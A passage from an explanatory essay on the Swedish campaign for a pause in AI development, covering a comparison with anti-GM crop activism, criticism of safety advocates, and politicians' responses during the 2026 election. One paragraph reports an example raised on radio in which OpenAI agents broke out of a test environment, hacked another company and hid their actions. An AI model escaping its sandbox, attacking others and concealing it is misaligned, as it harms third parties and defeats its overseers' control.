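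The campaigners against genetically modified crops were also lucky that mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed the public at the right time, although neither involved modified crops. Green parties were in several governments, and shoppers could easily refuse the food. AI is a harder target because many people already find it useful, its developers depend less on current customers than supermarkets do, and a Swedish ban would not stop anyone from training a model in California. The crops are also an awkward precedent because the scientific consensus is that they are safe, so the campaign's success does not show that the campaigners' fears were justified.

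Salter had doubts about the wider movement. In the seminar on 7 October 2025, he argued that AI safety advocates were deeply involved in developing modern AI and that many of their actions had sped up what they wanted to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious examples. Some of OpenAI's founders were afraid of leaving advanced AI to Google, and people who left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic. Both companies became leaders in the race to develop AI.

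It is hard to say how much slower the race would have been without them, since Google was working on similar methods. Salter's criticism applies most directly to people who tried to make AI safe by building it, which PauseAI has never done. But protesters who describe AI as immensely powerful may also convince a government or an investor to try to get it first.

### One raised hand

In June 2025, the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in the EU's AI rules, rather than in AI development (Haeck, 2025, *Swedish PM calls for a pause of the EU’s AI rules*). The next year, the campaigners behind RegleraAI.nu told voters that the 2026 election could be Sweden's last, and that Sweden must immediately start working for a global pause in AI development.

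Swedish Radio's news programme *Ekot* devoted three Saturdays to AI during a campaign in which the technology had hardly come up. This account comes from *Då är loppet redan kört* ("Then the race is already over"; Heath, 2026), a blog post by Carl Heath, who took part in the first programme. Häggström, who was also on that programme, brought up the pause. He put the risk of things going really badly for humanity at a two-digit percentage and wanted the parties to take it seriously. Two weeks later, on 5 September, the presenter Erika Mårtensson asked for a show of hands. Anton Bylin of the Green Party was the only one of the eight representatives to raise his hand.

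Their reasons were similar to those given in 2023. Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party said that the United States and China would continue regardless, leaving AI development to those who did not play by the rules. Erik Slottner, the Christian Democrat minister responsible for digitalisation, did not believe that AI would threaten humanity's existence during the coming term. If it did, he said, the race was already over, and it would be naive to think that a single Swedish minister could influence China's government. We cannot tell from a show of hands which politicians think a pause is undesirable and which only think it is impossible.

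Heath agreed that a pause was unrealistic but thought Slottner had drawn the wrong conclusion, since Sweden prepares for pandemics, wars and financial crises even though it cannot abolish them either. Mårtensson had given the politicians an example from that summer, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, hacked another company and tried to hide what they had done. According to Heath, the politicians did not take it up and were much more comfortable with taxes and schools.

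By December, PauseAI Sweden was appealing to all the parties. Hådén argued in *Syre* on 4 December, under a headline calling for a broad unity government, that AI was developing faster than society's ability to control it and that the risk called for cooperation across the left and right blocs. The parties had been struggling to form any government. On 17 November, Söderström (2026) reported in *Talmannen* ("The Speaker") that Ulf Kristersson had taken a week's break from exploring a centre-right coalition to see how the red-green parties' talks went. The speaker of the Riksdag wanted the process finished before Christmas.

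Cooperation is easier for a party to accept than a pause, and it would not oblige Sweden to stop anything by itself. No party is known to have answered Hådén's article, though it had been out for only a day when the demonstrators gathered at Medborgarplatsen. Bylin's raised hand is still the clearest known support for a pause from anyone in a Riksdag party.
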